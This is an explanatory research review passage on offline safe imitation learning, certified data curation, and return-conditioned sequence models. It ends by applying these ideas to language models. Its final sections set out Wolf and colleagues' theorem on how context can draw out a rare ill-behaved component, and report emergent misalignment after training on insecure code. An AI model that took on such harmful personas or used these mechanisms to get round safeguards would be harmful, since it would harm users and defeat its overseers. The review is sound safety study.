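Both papers measure cost relative to a reference policy trained with full information about rewards and costs. That reference may itself be over budget, so a policy that matches it has not necessarily met the budget. SafeMIL's reference was COptiDICE, which exceeded the budget on all six of SafeMIL's tasks when Haroon and Fleming trained it on the full DSRL logs. OSIL's reference, CDT, a sequence model conditioned on cost, exceeded it on four of the six. The references in the original experiments may have been safer, because they were trained on different selections of runs.

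### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to compare two short clips than to collect unsafe runs. CPL trains a policy directly from such comparisons, assuming they contain enough information to choose actions. Haroon and Fleming gave it 1,000 pairs of clips, with the safer clip in each pair labelled, and it stayed within budget on four of the 15 tasks.

PReSa, a method by Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, adds yes-or-no safety labels for short segments of runs to preference data. It aims to follow the preferences while satisfying a safety constraint based on the labels, enforced with an adjustable penalty. This can work only if the segments are long enough to show what makes a run unsafe. Like SafeMIL and OSIL, PReSa gives no statistical guarantee.

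### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming's own method, certified safety curation, selects whole runs, tests the selection and then clones it. It uses the same 1,000 comparisons, each between two 30-step clips, to learn a number V(s) for every situation, with higher values for safer ones. The model is

P(clip 1 is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(total V in clip 2 − total V in clip 1))

The comparisons constrain only the totals, and the clips contain 1% to 4% of the situations in each log. The value for any single situation is therefore unreliable, but the method scores a run by averaging V over hundreds of steps, and the errors largely cancel in that average.

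The method uses the yes-or-no budget labels on 200 randomly chosen runs only to check how many unsafe runs remain among those with the highest scores, not to compute the scores.

The first test covers the top 15% of runs, which include about 30 of the labelled ones. The procedure calculates how likely it would be to find as few unsafe runs among those 30 as it did if just over 25% of the group were unsafe. The group passes if this probability is 10% or less, which means that up to four of the 30 labelled runs can be unsafe. The procedure then tests the top 20%, 25% and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and returns the last group that passed.

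It can return a group that is more than 25% unsafe only if it wrongly passed the first such group it tested. The chance of that mistake is at most 10%, which gives the guarantee:

P(the procedure certifies a group, and over 25% of that group is unsafe) ≤ 10%

This holds even if the scores are useless, because groups chosen with bad scores will usually fail the test. But it requires correct labels on a random sample of the log.

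If the top 15% fails, the procedure does not certify any selection. It still returns one for cloning, labelled as uncertified, and bases its size on a cautious estimate of how much of the log is safe.

More labels can fix some refusals to issue a certificate. On PointGoal1, the cleanest group that could be found using the scores was about 12% unsafe, under the 25% limit, and 140 labels were enough for a 50% chance of a certificate. On CarGoal2 it was about 21% unsafe, and the same chance required 1,064 labels. On Swimmer it was 23.6% unsafe, and even 3,200 labels were not enough. If every group is more than 25% unsafe, the chance of a certificate stays at or below 10% regardless of the number of labels, and only a better way of scoring the runs, a looser limit or a different log can help.

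The guarantee limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate, but it doesn't mean that a given certificate has a 90% chance of being right. Haroon and Fleming repeated the procedure thousands of times with new random sets of 200 labels, and the results satisfied the guarantee on both PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. On PointGoal1, the procedure issued a certificate 65% of the time, and 7% of those certificates were false. On PointGoal2, it issued one only 5% of the time, and every one was false.

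Dividing the 10% by the chance of a certificate gives a limit on the share of certificates that are false. For PointGoal1, where that chance is 65%, the limit is 10/65, or about 15%. A user with only one set of labels must estimate the chance of a certificate from those labels. Limits based on such estimates held in every case where certificates were reasonably common, but often failed where they were rare. Certificates that the procedure seldom issues therefore deserve suspicion.

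### Results on the 15 tasks

Certified curation produced policies within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it certified its selections on only four of them: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The other eight safe policies came from uncertified selections. One reason for the difference is that the test counts a run with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe when the budget is 25, although a policy can copy many such runs and still have an average cost within budget.

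| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the whole log | None | 2 of 15 |
| CPL | 1,000 comparisons | 4 of 15 |
| COptiDICE | Cost of every step | 2 of 15 |
| CDT | Cost of every step | 5 of 15 |
| Clone all runs within budget | A label on every run | 12 of 15 |
| Clone runs chosen by a classifier | 200 labelled runs | 11 of 15 |
| Certified curation | 1,000 comparisons and 200 labelled runs | 12 of 15 |

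The classifier's results in the table show that most of the benefit came from choosing good runs and cloning them, and 200 labels were enough for that. The comparisons added only one safe task. Their main advantage is that they leave the labels free for testing, because labels used to train a classifier can't also give an unbiased check of its choices.

Haroon and Fleming also tried five tasks from another simulator without changing any settings. Every policy stayed within a budget of 10. On DroneRun, however, the reward fell to 42, from 383 for plain cloning. The policy had become safe by hardly doing the task, and the procedure does not detect this.

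### A clean training set can produce an unsafe policy

The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, which is within the 25% limit, but the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies cloned only from runs within budget had average costs above budget: 37 on Swimmer, and 44 on PointCircle2, where the budget was 25.

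In HalfCheetah, Haroon and Fleming cloned a policy from the runs with the lowest rewards. Those runs had an average cost of 40, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming describe low-reward runs as incoherent behaviour, and cloning such runs reproduced neither their rewards nor their costs.

A cleaner training set usually helps. Across 235 pairs of selections and cloned policies, the share of unsafe runs in the selection explained about 41% of the variation in policy cost within tasks. There is also a theoretical bound on the policy's cost, but it grows with the square of the run length, like the bound on DML-IL's shortfall. Over 1,000 steps, an average cloning error of 0.001 adds twice the highest possible cost of a run to the bound, so it can't be used to certify policies on these tasks.

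The direct solution is to test the policy by running it. Haroon and Fleming ran each of their policies another 2,000 times. On 10 of the 15 tasks, they could show with 90% confidence that each of the five trained policies had an average cost within budget.

These tests also revealed problems that were not apparent from the training data. On PointCircle1, three of the five policies had average costs between 5 and 7, but the other two had 28 and 59. The size and purity of the selected data explained only about a tenth of the variation between policies trained on the same task. But testing a policy this way means running it before anyone knows whether it is safe, which training on a log was supposed to avoid.

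### Whole runs or single steps?

Certified curation keeps or rejects whole runs, so rejecting an unsafe run also discards its good parts. Many methods instead weight each step separately. Haroon and Fleming use an imaginary corridor to show how weighting steps can fail.

An agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one at every step of the corridor. One fifth of the logged runs come from an expert who always chooses the safe action. In the rest, each choice is safe with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Over ten steps, about 22% of the logged runs are entirely safe (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰).

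The situation at each step includes only the agent's position, so a cloned policy can't distinguish an expert's run from someone else's. It learns the average behaviour, which is safe with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 at each step, so it completes ten steps safely with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. A policy cloned only from the wholly safe runs always acts safely, because its training data contains only safe actions.

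Giving safe actions more weight helps, but the weight has to grow with the length of the corridor. For a 95% chance of a completely safe run, a safe action needs about 61 times the weight of a risky one over ten steps, and over 6,000 times over 1,000 steps. Haroon and Fleming's main version of step weighting caps this ratio at 20, so it would produce a completely safe run 86% of the time over ten steps and almost never over 1,000.

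The example favours selecting whole runs in two ways. First, the learner doesn't know the exact cost of each step. If it did, it could delete the risky steps and clone the rest, which would also produce a perfectly safe policy. Second, the expert supplies wholly safe runs to select. Without the expert, only about 3% of ten-step runs would be wholly safe, and practically no 100-step runs would be.

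Haroon and Fleming therefore tested step weighting on nine of the DSRL tasks, using the simulator's exact costs to rule out errors from a learned cost function. Policies stayed within budget on two tasks when the weights were based on the cost of each step, and on only one when they were based on the future cost in the logged run. The strongest version, which used a model of the environment to compare each action with alternatives, stayed within budget on five. Certified curation's whole-run selection did so on eight.

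They think this happens because safety often depends on a whole manoeuvre. One driver might avoid an obstacle by slowing down early and turning late, and another by keeping her speed and turning early. Both are safe, but a policy that combines the second driver's speed with the first driver's late turn will crash. Weighting individual steps can produce such combinations. Cutting runs into segments seems to have a similar effect, since a policy cloned from all the safe segments in a log was within budget on only two of the 15 tasks.

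However, some of the evidence favours step weighting. When Haroon and Fleming based the weights on their learned values instead of exact costs, policies stayed within budget on seven of the nine tasks. They think this is because the learned values fall as a violation approaches, which gives an earlier warning than the cost itself. But several of these policies were safe largely because they did very little. On Hopper, the reward was 76, compared with 998 for whole-run selection.

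On PointGoal1, step weighting with sharper weights earned a clearly higher reward than the clone of the selected runs (10.8 versus 7.5). Its average cost was also higher (16 versus 9), but both were within the budget of 25. SafeMIL performed about equally well with either kind of weighting on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues compared them. Selecting whole runs is more reliable on these tasks, but it isn't always necessary.

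### What simulated costs and perfect labels leave untested

Haroon and Fleming took every safety label in their experiments from the simulator's cost function. To introduce errors, they reversed up to 30% of the comparisons. The scores became less accurate, but the rate of false certificates never rose above the 10% limit. The theory predicts this, because the guarantee depends only on the 200 labels used for testing.

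They never added errors to those 200 labels. If the people judging the runs miss one unsafe run in three, a group that appears 25% unsafe is really 37.5% unsafe, and the procedure could certify it. Labelling more runs in the same way would increase the procedure's statistical confidence without correcting the mistake. Someone would have to measure how often the judges miss unsafe runs, perhaps by investigating a few runs much more thoroughly.

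Safety may also be unusually easy to recognise in these simulations. When Haroon and Fleming trained the classifier on about 2,000 situations from the 200 labelled runs, instead of about 200,000, it still led to safe policies on 10 of the 15 tasks. Giving it the exact total cost of each run instead of a yes-or-no label made little difference. They conclude that a few easily separated features determine safety in these tasks. On four of the five speed tasks, the learned value was most sensitive to the input that defines the cost. Harmful conversations or unsafe medical decisions may be much harder to recognise, and 200 labels might not be enough for them.

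A simulator's cost function also defines all the harm that counts. On a real road, a run could keep its recorded cost within the limit and still cause harm that nobody thought to include. Unlike the Atari tests, these experiments also didn't hide any information that the demonstrators had used. Their results therefore show how well a learner can avoid harm that someone has defined and measured correctly, when the logs leave out nothing important.

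## Does asking a sequence model for safe behaviour produce it?

Cloning only the safe runs discards the rest of the log. An alternative is to mark every run with its outcome, train on all of them, and then ask the model for a run marked safe. This suits sequence models, which predict each item in a series from the items before it.

The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, built on the kind of neural network used for language models. At each step of a logged run, its input includes the total reward that the rest of the run earned, and it learns to predict the demonstrator's action. At deployment, the user enters the total reward they want. CDT, one of the methods in Haroon and Fleming's comparison, also takes the total cost of the rest of the run as input. According to *CORMA* (2026), CDT starts with the budget as its cost target and subtracts each cost as the agent incurs it.

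The agent must measure its own harm as it acts to track how much more it is allowed, which is easy in a simulator but not on a road. If it exceeds its limit, the remaining allowance becomes negative. No logged run matches a negative allowance, because recorded harm is never below zero.

### Safe by luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model does with unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, it chooses action a in situation s with probability

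P(a | s, outcome) = P(a | s) × P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

The model starts from what demonstrators usually did and shifts towards actions that often came before the requested outcome.

Suppose that in 80% of logged runs the demonstrator takes a gamble that causes an accident 10% of the time, and in the other 20% the demonstrator takes a harmless action. Out of 100 runs, 92 end without an accident, and 72 of those include the gamble. A model asked for a run without an accident imitates these 92 runs, so it gambles 72/92, or 78%, of the time. Its accident rate is 7.8%, compared with 8% for the demonstrators. A longer log would make the 78% more precise but would not lower it.

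For a single choice, the request lowers the accident rate by

variance of p / (1 − average of p)

where p is the accident probability of each action, weighted by how often demonstrators took it. If the gamble went wrong only 1% of the time, the rate would fall from 0.8% to 0.798%. Asking for safety therefore does least about rare accidents, because nearly everyone who risks one gets away with it.

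Asking for a high reward as well as safety can make accidents more frequent. If a gamble causes an accident 10% of the time and otherwise earns 10, while the harmless action always earns 5, then only gambling ever earns 10 without an accident. A model asked for a reward of 10 and no accident therefore always gambles. It has accidents 10% of the time, more often than the demonstrators, who sometimes chose the harmless action.

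Deleting the bad runs and cloning the rest has the same weakness as asking a sequence model for a good outcome, because for a single decision the two methods are the same calculation. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested both on a choice between an option that pays off with probability 1 − p and a worse one that pays off with probability p. Demonstrators chose the better option only a fraction p of the time. Both methods chose each option half the time, whatever p was. When p is 10%, that gives a 50% success rate, while always choosing the better option would give 90%.

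This may be one reason whole-run selection did well on simulated robots. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that common benchmarks, including robot locomotion, are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

A model can also avoid a good action because demonstrators usually followed it with a bad one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose half the drivers take a mountain road, where the 10% who brake before a bend are safe and the rest crash. The other half take a highway, where 10% crash whatever they do. A model asked for a safe run takes the highway 90% of the time, because few drivers got through the mountain road safely. But if it took the mountain road, it would always brake before the bend and never crash.

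### When does the request work?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee that depends on two numbers. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the demonstrators' runs must achieve exactly the requested total reward. At each step, the reward and next situation may differ from a fixed result with probability at most ε. The user must also reduce the request by each reward received. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the model then falls short of the request by at most

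ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is zero, the model earns the reward the user asked for. With ε at 0.001 and α at 0.1, the bound is 1.2 for a ten-step run, where the maximum reward is 10. For a 100-step run, the bound is 120, which is more than the maximum reward for a run of that length, so it guarantees nothing.

Even without randomness, the model may need an enormous log. In one example with runs of H steps, the model prefers the better first action only if the request matches fewer than one in 10^(H/2) logged runs. For 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. A large enough log would contain such runs, so the problem here is a shortage of data. Methods that estimate the value of single steps can need far less data, because they can combine steps from different runs. Return-conditioned models can't combine steps this way in general, even with unlimited data.

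*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to cost. In this version, α is the share of runs that match both the requested reward and the requested cost, so it can be very small if the user asks for high reward and low cost. The printed inequality limits how far the cost can fall below the requested level, but safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above that level. The same proof steps appear to establish that limit too.

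### Asking only for what the agent controls

The remedy for luck is to ask the model only for outcomes that don't depend on it. Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a model reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that a logged run achieved it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The goal of avoiding an accident doesn't meet this condition when the accident depends on chance, but the goal of choosing the harmless action does.

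Their method, ESPER, first sorts runs into groups. It trains the grouping to help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, so lucky and unlucky gamblers should end up together. It then labels each run with its group's average result and trains the model on those labels. In the first example, the gamblers' label would be a 10% accident rate and the others' would be 0%. A model asked for 0% would always choose the harmless action.

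They tested ESPER on a gambling problem, Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that 1 is the best possible average:

| Task | Ask for a high reward | Ask for a high group average (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't allow for random rewards and may blend two very different behaviours that have the same average. Their own method replaces the requested total with a learned code for the rest of the run, which can describe the agent's later actions but is not allowed to carry information about chance events. The user picks the code with the best predicted result. On a slippery grid where 70% of the logged actions were random, their method performed reasonably, while the Decision Transformer was little better than plain cloning.

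They also proved that the policy will, on average, achieve the result predicted for each code if training is perfect and the logged actions have the same consequences as they would for the learner. Hidden confounding breaks the second assumption, even when luck has been removed from the request. Fast passes at the junction had the lower near-miss rate, so a user who asked for that rate would get a car that always drives fast, which is the more dangerous policy if drivers had been slowing for pedestrians that the log does not record.

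### How cost-conditioned transformers perform

Bai and colleagues tested CDT on 34 DSRL tasks, giving the same trained policy three different budgets on each. They divided the cost by the budget and averaged the three results. On this average, CDT was within budget on 23 tasks. Policies trained to clone only the low-cost runs were within budget on 28, but earned less reward on average.

Their own version, RCDT, was within budget on 29 tasks and earned more than either. On nine of those tasks, its average cost was at least 95% of the budget. RCDT gives more weight to runs with high reward and low cost, and adds an estimate of future reward and a penalty for predicted cost. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what the request can achieve alone.

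Because of the averaging, a policy can also exceed one budget and still be labelled safe. For example, a policy that uses 1.6 times the strictest budget and half of each of the other two has an average of 0.87, which counts as safe.

The 34 tasks leave out the button tasks. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, CDT went over budget on all eight goal and button tasks, even when they asked for only a fifth of the permitted cost. It became safe when they retrained it on runs that their procedure had certified. CDT probably went over budget at first because few logged runs combined such a low cost with a good reward, so it had little relevant data to learn from. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the 40% of runs with the highest rewards from the HalfCheetah log, which raised CDT's cost from 0.04 to 1.64 times the budget.

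### Mistaking a choice for knowledge

A second failure can occur even when the model isn't asked for a particular outcome. A sequence model's input includes its own earlier actions, which it treats as if a demonstrator had chosen them. If the demonstrators acted on information missing from the model's input, the model infers that information from its own actions, even though it chose them without that information.

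Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The log records which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew beforehand.

If someone sees the expert open box 1, the prize must be there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

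The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that she opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. A model that imitates her without knowing where the prize is opens each box half the time. Its choice is no evidence about the prize, so those two factors drop out:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½

A model trained to predict the log also applies the first formula to its own actions. Whichever box it chooses, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. No imitator could choose better here without more information, but false certainty can make later decisions worse.

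They show this with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. After the model pulls an arm once, the two formulas give these probabilities that it is the best one:

| | Own pull treated as the expert's | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
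| The arm pays off | 82% | 43% |
| The arm doesn't pay off | 33% | 8% |

The deluded model becomes more confident that an arm is the best after that arm fails. When the model pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds of that arm over any other by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The failure divides those odds by only 3. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds, and a long series of failures makes the model almost certain that it has found the best arm.

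In one of three 20-round runs, the deluded model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, though that arm gave a reward only five times. Another run also settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

The same mistake could be dangerous in driving. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because a forecast warned them of ice. A car trained on records of their driving that omit the forecast might conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

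Requesting an outcome can cause a similar delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model treats the goal as evidence about the hidden situation, when it is only the user's choice. Suppose 20% of roads have ice that nobody can see, and fast drivers crash on half of the icy roads and never elsewhere. This is the gamble from the first example, with a 10% accident rate. Only 11% of fast trips without a crash were on icy roads, so a model asked for a safe trip would act as if ice were about half as common as it is.

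### Why the remedy needs the causal structure

The remedy is to learn from what the environment does and to draw no conclusions from having chosen an action. Let θ be the hidden context, such as the position of the prize or the presence of ice. After some steps, the model should weight each possible θ in proportion to

P(θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, θ) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂, θ) × …

and then act as the expert would, averaged over those weights. The deluded version also multiplies in the probability that the expert would have chosen each past action. Vuorio and colleagues call the corrected version the interventional policy.

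The log alone doesn't justify dropping those factors. Suppose a host waits until someone opens a box and then slips the prize into it. Every opened box contains a prize, as in the expert's log, but now opening box 1 causes the prize to be there. P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) is therefore 1, whereas it is ½ if the prize was in place before the choice. Both cases produce the same log, however long it is, so dropping the factors requires knowing from another source when the prize was placed.

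Training a model to predict consequences and then comparing actions doesn't avoid this, as *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) notes. A model trained on the box log would predict a prize from either box.

If the expert is available, Ortega and colleagues can train the correct policy directly. The model acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden context, says what she would have done at each point. A fixed log doesn't contain those answers. If the model opens a different box from the one in the recorded run, the log doesn't show how that run would have continued. Switching to another run that starts with the model's choice doesn't help, because its hidden context may be different. Ortega and colleagues stress that this isn't due to a shortage of data, and in 2021 they described learning such a policy from a log alone as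 an open problem.

### Recovering the corrected policy from a log

Vuorio and colleagues proved that the interventional policy can be identified from a log under strong assumptions. They assumed that the hidden context stays the same throughout each run, that the log contains infinitely many runs of infinite length, and that every pair of situation and action recurs infinitely often in every run, a condition called recurrence.

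The proof treats each logged run as a sample of one hidden context. For each run, the learner counts how often the expert took each action and what followed. When the learner acts for itself, it gives more weight to logged runs whose counts predict the outcomes of its own actions so far, then averages the expert's behaviour over the runs with those weights. With the slot machines, if arm 3 keeps failing, runs in which arm 3 usually paid off lose weight.

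Recurrence is hard to satisfy in the cases that matter for safety. A fatal crash ends the run, so no situation can recur after it. Runs by careful drivers who never speed past a pedestrian contain no examples of that action. The other assumption, that the context stays fixed during a run, fails when conditions change, such as when one stretch of road is icy. Like separating demonstrators by type, the result needs long runs in which something stays constant.

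Their practical method avoids recurrence by letting the agent explore the environment. The agent learns to infer the hidden context from the results of its actions, then clones the expert using the inferred context. The method matched training with a live expert on two of three simulated control tasks and came close on the third. One of the three tasks was a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped. These results are good evidence for the correction, but a learner that has only logged data can't do the exploration this method requires.

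Even a perfect interventional policy isn't safe at first. If 20% of roads are icy and the expert drives fast on all the others, the policy begins by driving fast 80% of the time, whether or not there is ice. It then learns that a road is icy when the car skids.

Treating a model's own actions as interventions also doesn't separate safe demonstrators from unsafe ones. Suppose half the drivers take risks at 10% of steps and half at 90%, and both types face the same roads. After one risky action, a model that treats its actions as if a demonstrator had taken them will put the chance that it is imitating a reckless driver at 90%, and will probably continue recklessly. A model that treats its actions as interventions gets no evidence from them about which type to imitate, so it takes risks at half of all steps in every run, which is also the first model's average across runs.

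### When both failures disappear

Both problems become small when the recorded situation and the action almost determine what happens next, regardless of who chose the action. There is then little luck to select for, and hidden context can hardly affect the outcome. How small the problems need to be depends on the accident budget. A gamble that goes wrong 1% of the time is nearly deterministic, but in the earlier example the request still left an accident rate of 0.798%, about eight times a budget of one accident in 1,000 runs.

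Self-delusion also disappears if observations reveal the hidden context. A car with a reliable ice sensor gets no more information about ice from its own speed, so it doesn't matter whether the model treats that speed as a demonstrator's choice or its own. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the delusion is small when most of the evidence about the context comes from the environment, and large when the expert's actions are predictable but the environment is noisy. The sensor removes only the luck of whether the road was icy. If cars skid at random on ice that everyone can see, a request for a safe trip will still select lucky drivers.

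A log can make outcomes look more predictable than they are. In the expert's records, opening a box leads to a prize every time, so the box problem appears deterministic. To find out that it isn't, someone who doesn't know where the prize is would have to open some boxes.

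## What does a corpus containing harmful conduct determine about a language model?

A language model is also a sequence model. Its log is text, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote it. At each step, the situation is the text so far, called the context, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model to predict the next token is therefore behaviour cloning, and it minimises the same quantity, called the loss, as training a cloned driver. Given unlimited text, a flexible enough model reproduces how often each token followed each context, regardless of who wrote the text.

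Most of what lay behind the authors' choices is missing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a writer who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate, and then writes something. Only the writing reaches the learner. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as a mixture over unrecorded states z, such as an author's emotions, beliefs and goals:

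p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

Here c is the context, u is what comes next, and the sum runs over every possible z.

A model can still infer a lot about z, because one author usually writes a whole document. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. No article named its author's type. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time. Telling these demonstrators apart was easy because there were only three types, with very different beliefs.

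### Where text differs from a driving log

A driving log records what the driver did, but novels, court reports, safety manuals and warnings often describe harmful conduct that their authors did not commit. The training loss does not depend on whether an author committed the conduct or only described it. To predict a villain's next line, a model needs some representation of the villain, so a corpus contains demonstrations by fictional characters as well as by authors.

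Descriptions can change a model's behaviour without any demonstration. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

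This makes it hard to say how much unsafe behaviour a corpus contains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used an automatic classifier to score a 500-billion-token corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents that scored 3 or more made up 5.5% of the tokens. That figure depends on the chosen threshold and measures only the text, so it doesn't show what share of authors behaved harmfully or predict how often a model trained on the corpus will behave harmfully.

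Text also rarely records its consequences, so any judgement of harm has to rely on the text itself. A program with a security hole looks the same whether or not anyone exploited it.

Training on the corpus, called pretraining, produces a base model, which is the cloned policy. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot by training it further on conversations, so that it answers users as a helpful assistant. This post-training changes the policy, so what was true of the base model may not be true of the chatbot.

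### How a rare component can take over

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has any context. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).

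Context changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of P₋ become

α / (1 − α) × P₋(context) / P₊(context)

Suppose the odds of P₋ against P₊ start at 1 to 1,000, and each sentence in the context doubles them because it is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After ten sentences the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even, and after twenty they are more than 1,000 to 1. The same calculation applies to a sequence model that treats its own risky driving as evidence of a reckless demonstrator.

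The theorem has two main conditions. After any context, the average score of P₋ must be at most γ, where γ is some number below zero. P₋ must also be distinguishable from P₊. This means that each further sentence of its text raises the logarithm of the odds by more than a fixed amount β on average, however much text came before. There is then some context of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. In the example β is log 2, or about 0.69, so for an ε of 0.1 the formula gives about 16 sentences.

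Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the ill-behaved component 1,000 times rarer adds only ten sentences to the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for several common safeguards. Placing fixed instructions before the user's text increases the required length roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the user has to outweigh the evidence for P₊ from the model's well-behaved replies. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds log(n)/β sentences, so choosing from 1,000 answers adds another ten.

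To find realistic values of α and β, Wolf and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 models. There is no natural way to extract a model's components, so they fine-tuned copies to behave badly and used these in place of P₋. The behaviours included agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are far from the most dangerous. Possible values of log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, and of β from 5 to 20. At the low ends of these ranges, α is about 1 in 66 million and a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. For one chat model, the fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, and its average behaviour turned bad at around that length, although some answers still contained attempts to avoid the bad behaviour.

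The chat model's β was about five times the base model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also more distinguishable (higher β), though they leave the question open. If training cut α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion but raised β from 0.69 to 3.5, reaching even odds would take six sentences instead of ten.

### Is there one harmful component?

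The paper's abstract applies the result, within the limits of its framework, to any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of exhibiting. Those limits exclude some simple cases. Suppose that one sentence in ten in every document is harmful, independently of the others. Harmful sentences are common, but no context makes another one more likely. No component of this mixture produces sustained harmful text, so the theorem does not apply. If instead one author in ten wrote only harmful sentences and the rest wrote none, the overall share would be the same, but a single harmful sentence would reveal which kind of author was writing.

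Even when a corpus contains persistently harmful sources, they can be grouped in more than one way. Suppose that 1% of documents contain only harmful sentences, another 4% contain 60% harmful sentences, and the rest contain hardly any harmful sentences. Harmful sentences score −1 and all other sentences score +1.

| What the analyst counts as ill-behaved | α | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wholly harmful documents | 1% | −1 |
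| Those and the 60% documents | 5% | −0.2 |

In the second row γ is only −0.2 because some contexts point to the milder documents. Both rows describe the same corpus and the same trained model. The theorem applies to both splits but gives a different guarantee for each. The corpus alone doesn't determine α, because α depends on how the analyst splits it.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the badly behaved component stays distinguishable from the rest of the model. Suppose the first sentence doubles that component's odds, but each later sentence adds only half as much to the log odds as the one before. Together, the sentences can then multiply the odds by at most four, so odds of 1 to 1,000 never rise above 1 to 250. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the decline is slower and follows a power law. They also found that their badly behaved copy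 of the model stayed distinguishable over the lengths they tested, but they had trained it to be different. They argue that the copy should resemble a real component if the original model learned from similar text. That is plausible, but they did not check it against the training data.

Real contexts are finite, which helps only if β is small. At a β of 0.001, going from 1 in 1,000 to even odds takes about 6,900 sentences, so a limit on the length of users' messages could prevent it. At a β of 5, it takes only two sentences. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so a separate filter could still block a harmful answer.

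The theorem gives a good reason to distrust tests of a model's default behaviour, though it does not prove that every model can be made to do anything its corpus contains. A component with a weight of 1 in 66 million would probably not appear in a million samples taken without context, and a tester would need about 200 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the related point that a model may hardly express a harmful persona by default but express it strongly when instructed to.

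### Selecting a persona

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persists across text from one speaker. Describing a language model as a mixture of human speakers works best for base models. According to Kang and colleagues, models can no longer be described simply as such mixtures after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. In their tests, base models assigned human dialogue about the same likelihood as their own output, whereas instruction-tuned models assigned human dialogue a much lower likelihood than their own output.

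Marks and colleagues argue that much of the account still holds after post-training. In their view, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit this idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and an author known as janus, who both wrote in 2022.

The formal version of *the persona selection model* is again Bayesian. Pretraining gives a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Personas that would have given the example's response to its request gain weight. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it further.

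Some of the best evidence comes from training that had surprisingly broad effects. Marks and colleagues cite work by Betley and others, who trained models to insert security holes when users made simple coding requests. The models then expressed desires to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. On the persona account, someone who sabotages other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training gave malicious personas more weight. Training on the same code did not have this broader effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits the persona account because doing what a user asks is little evidence of malice.

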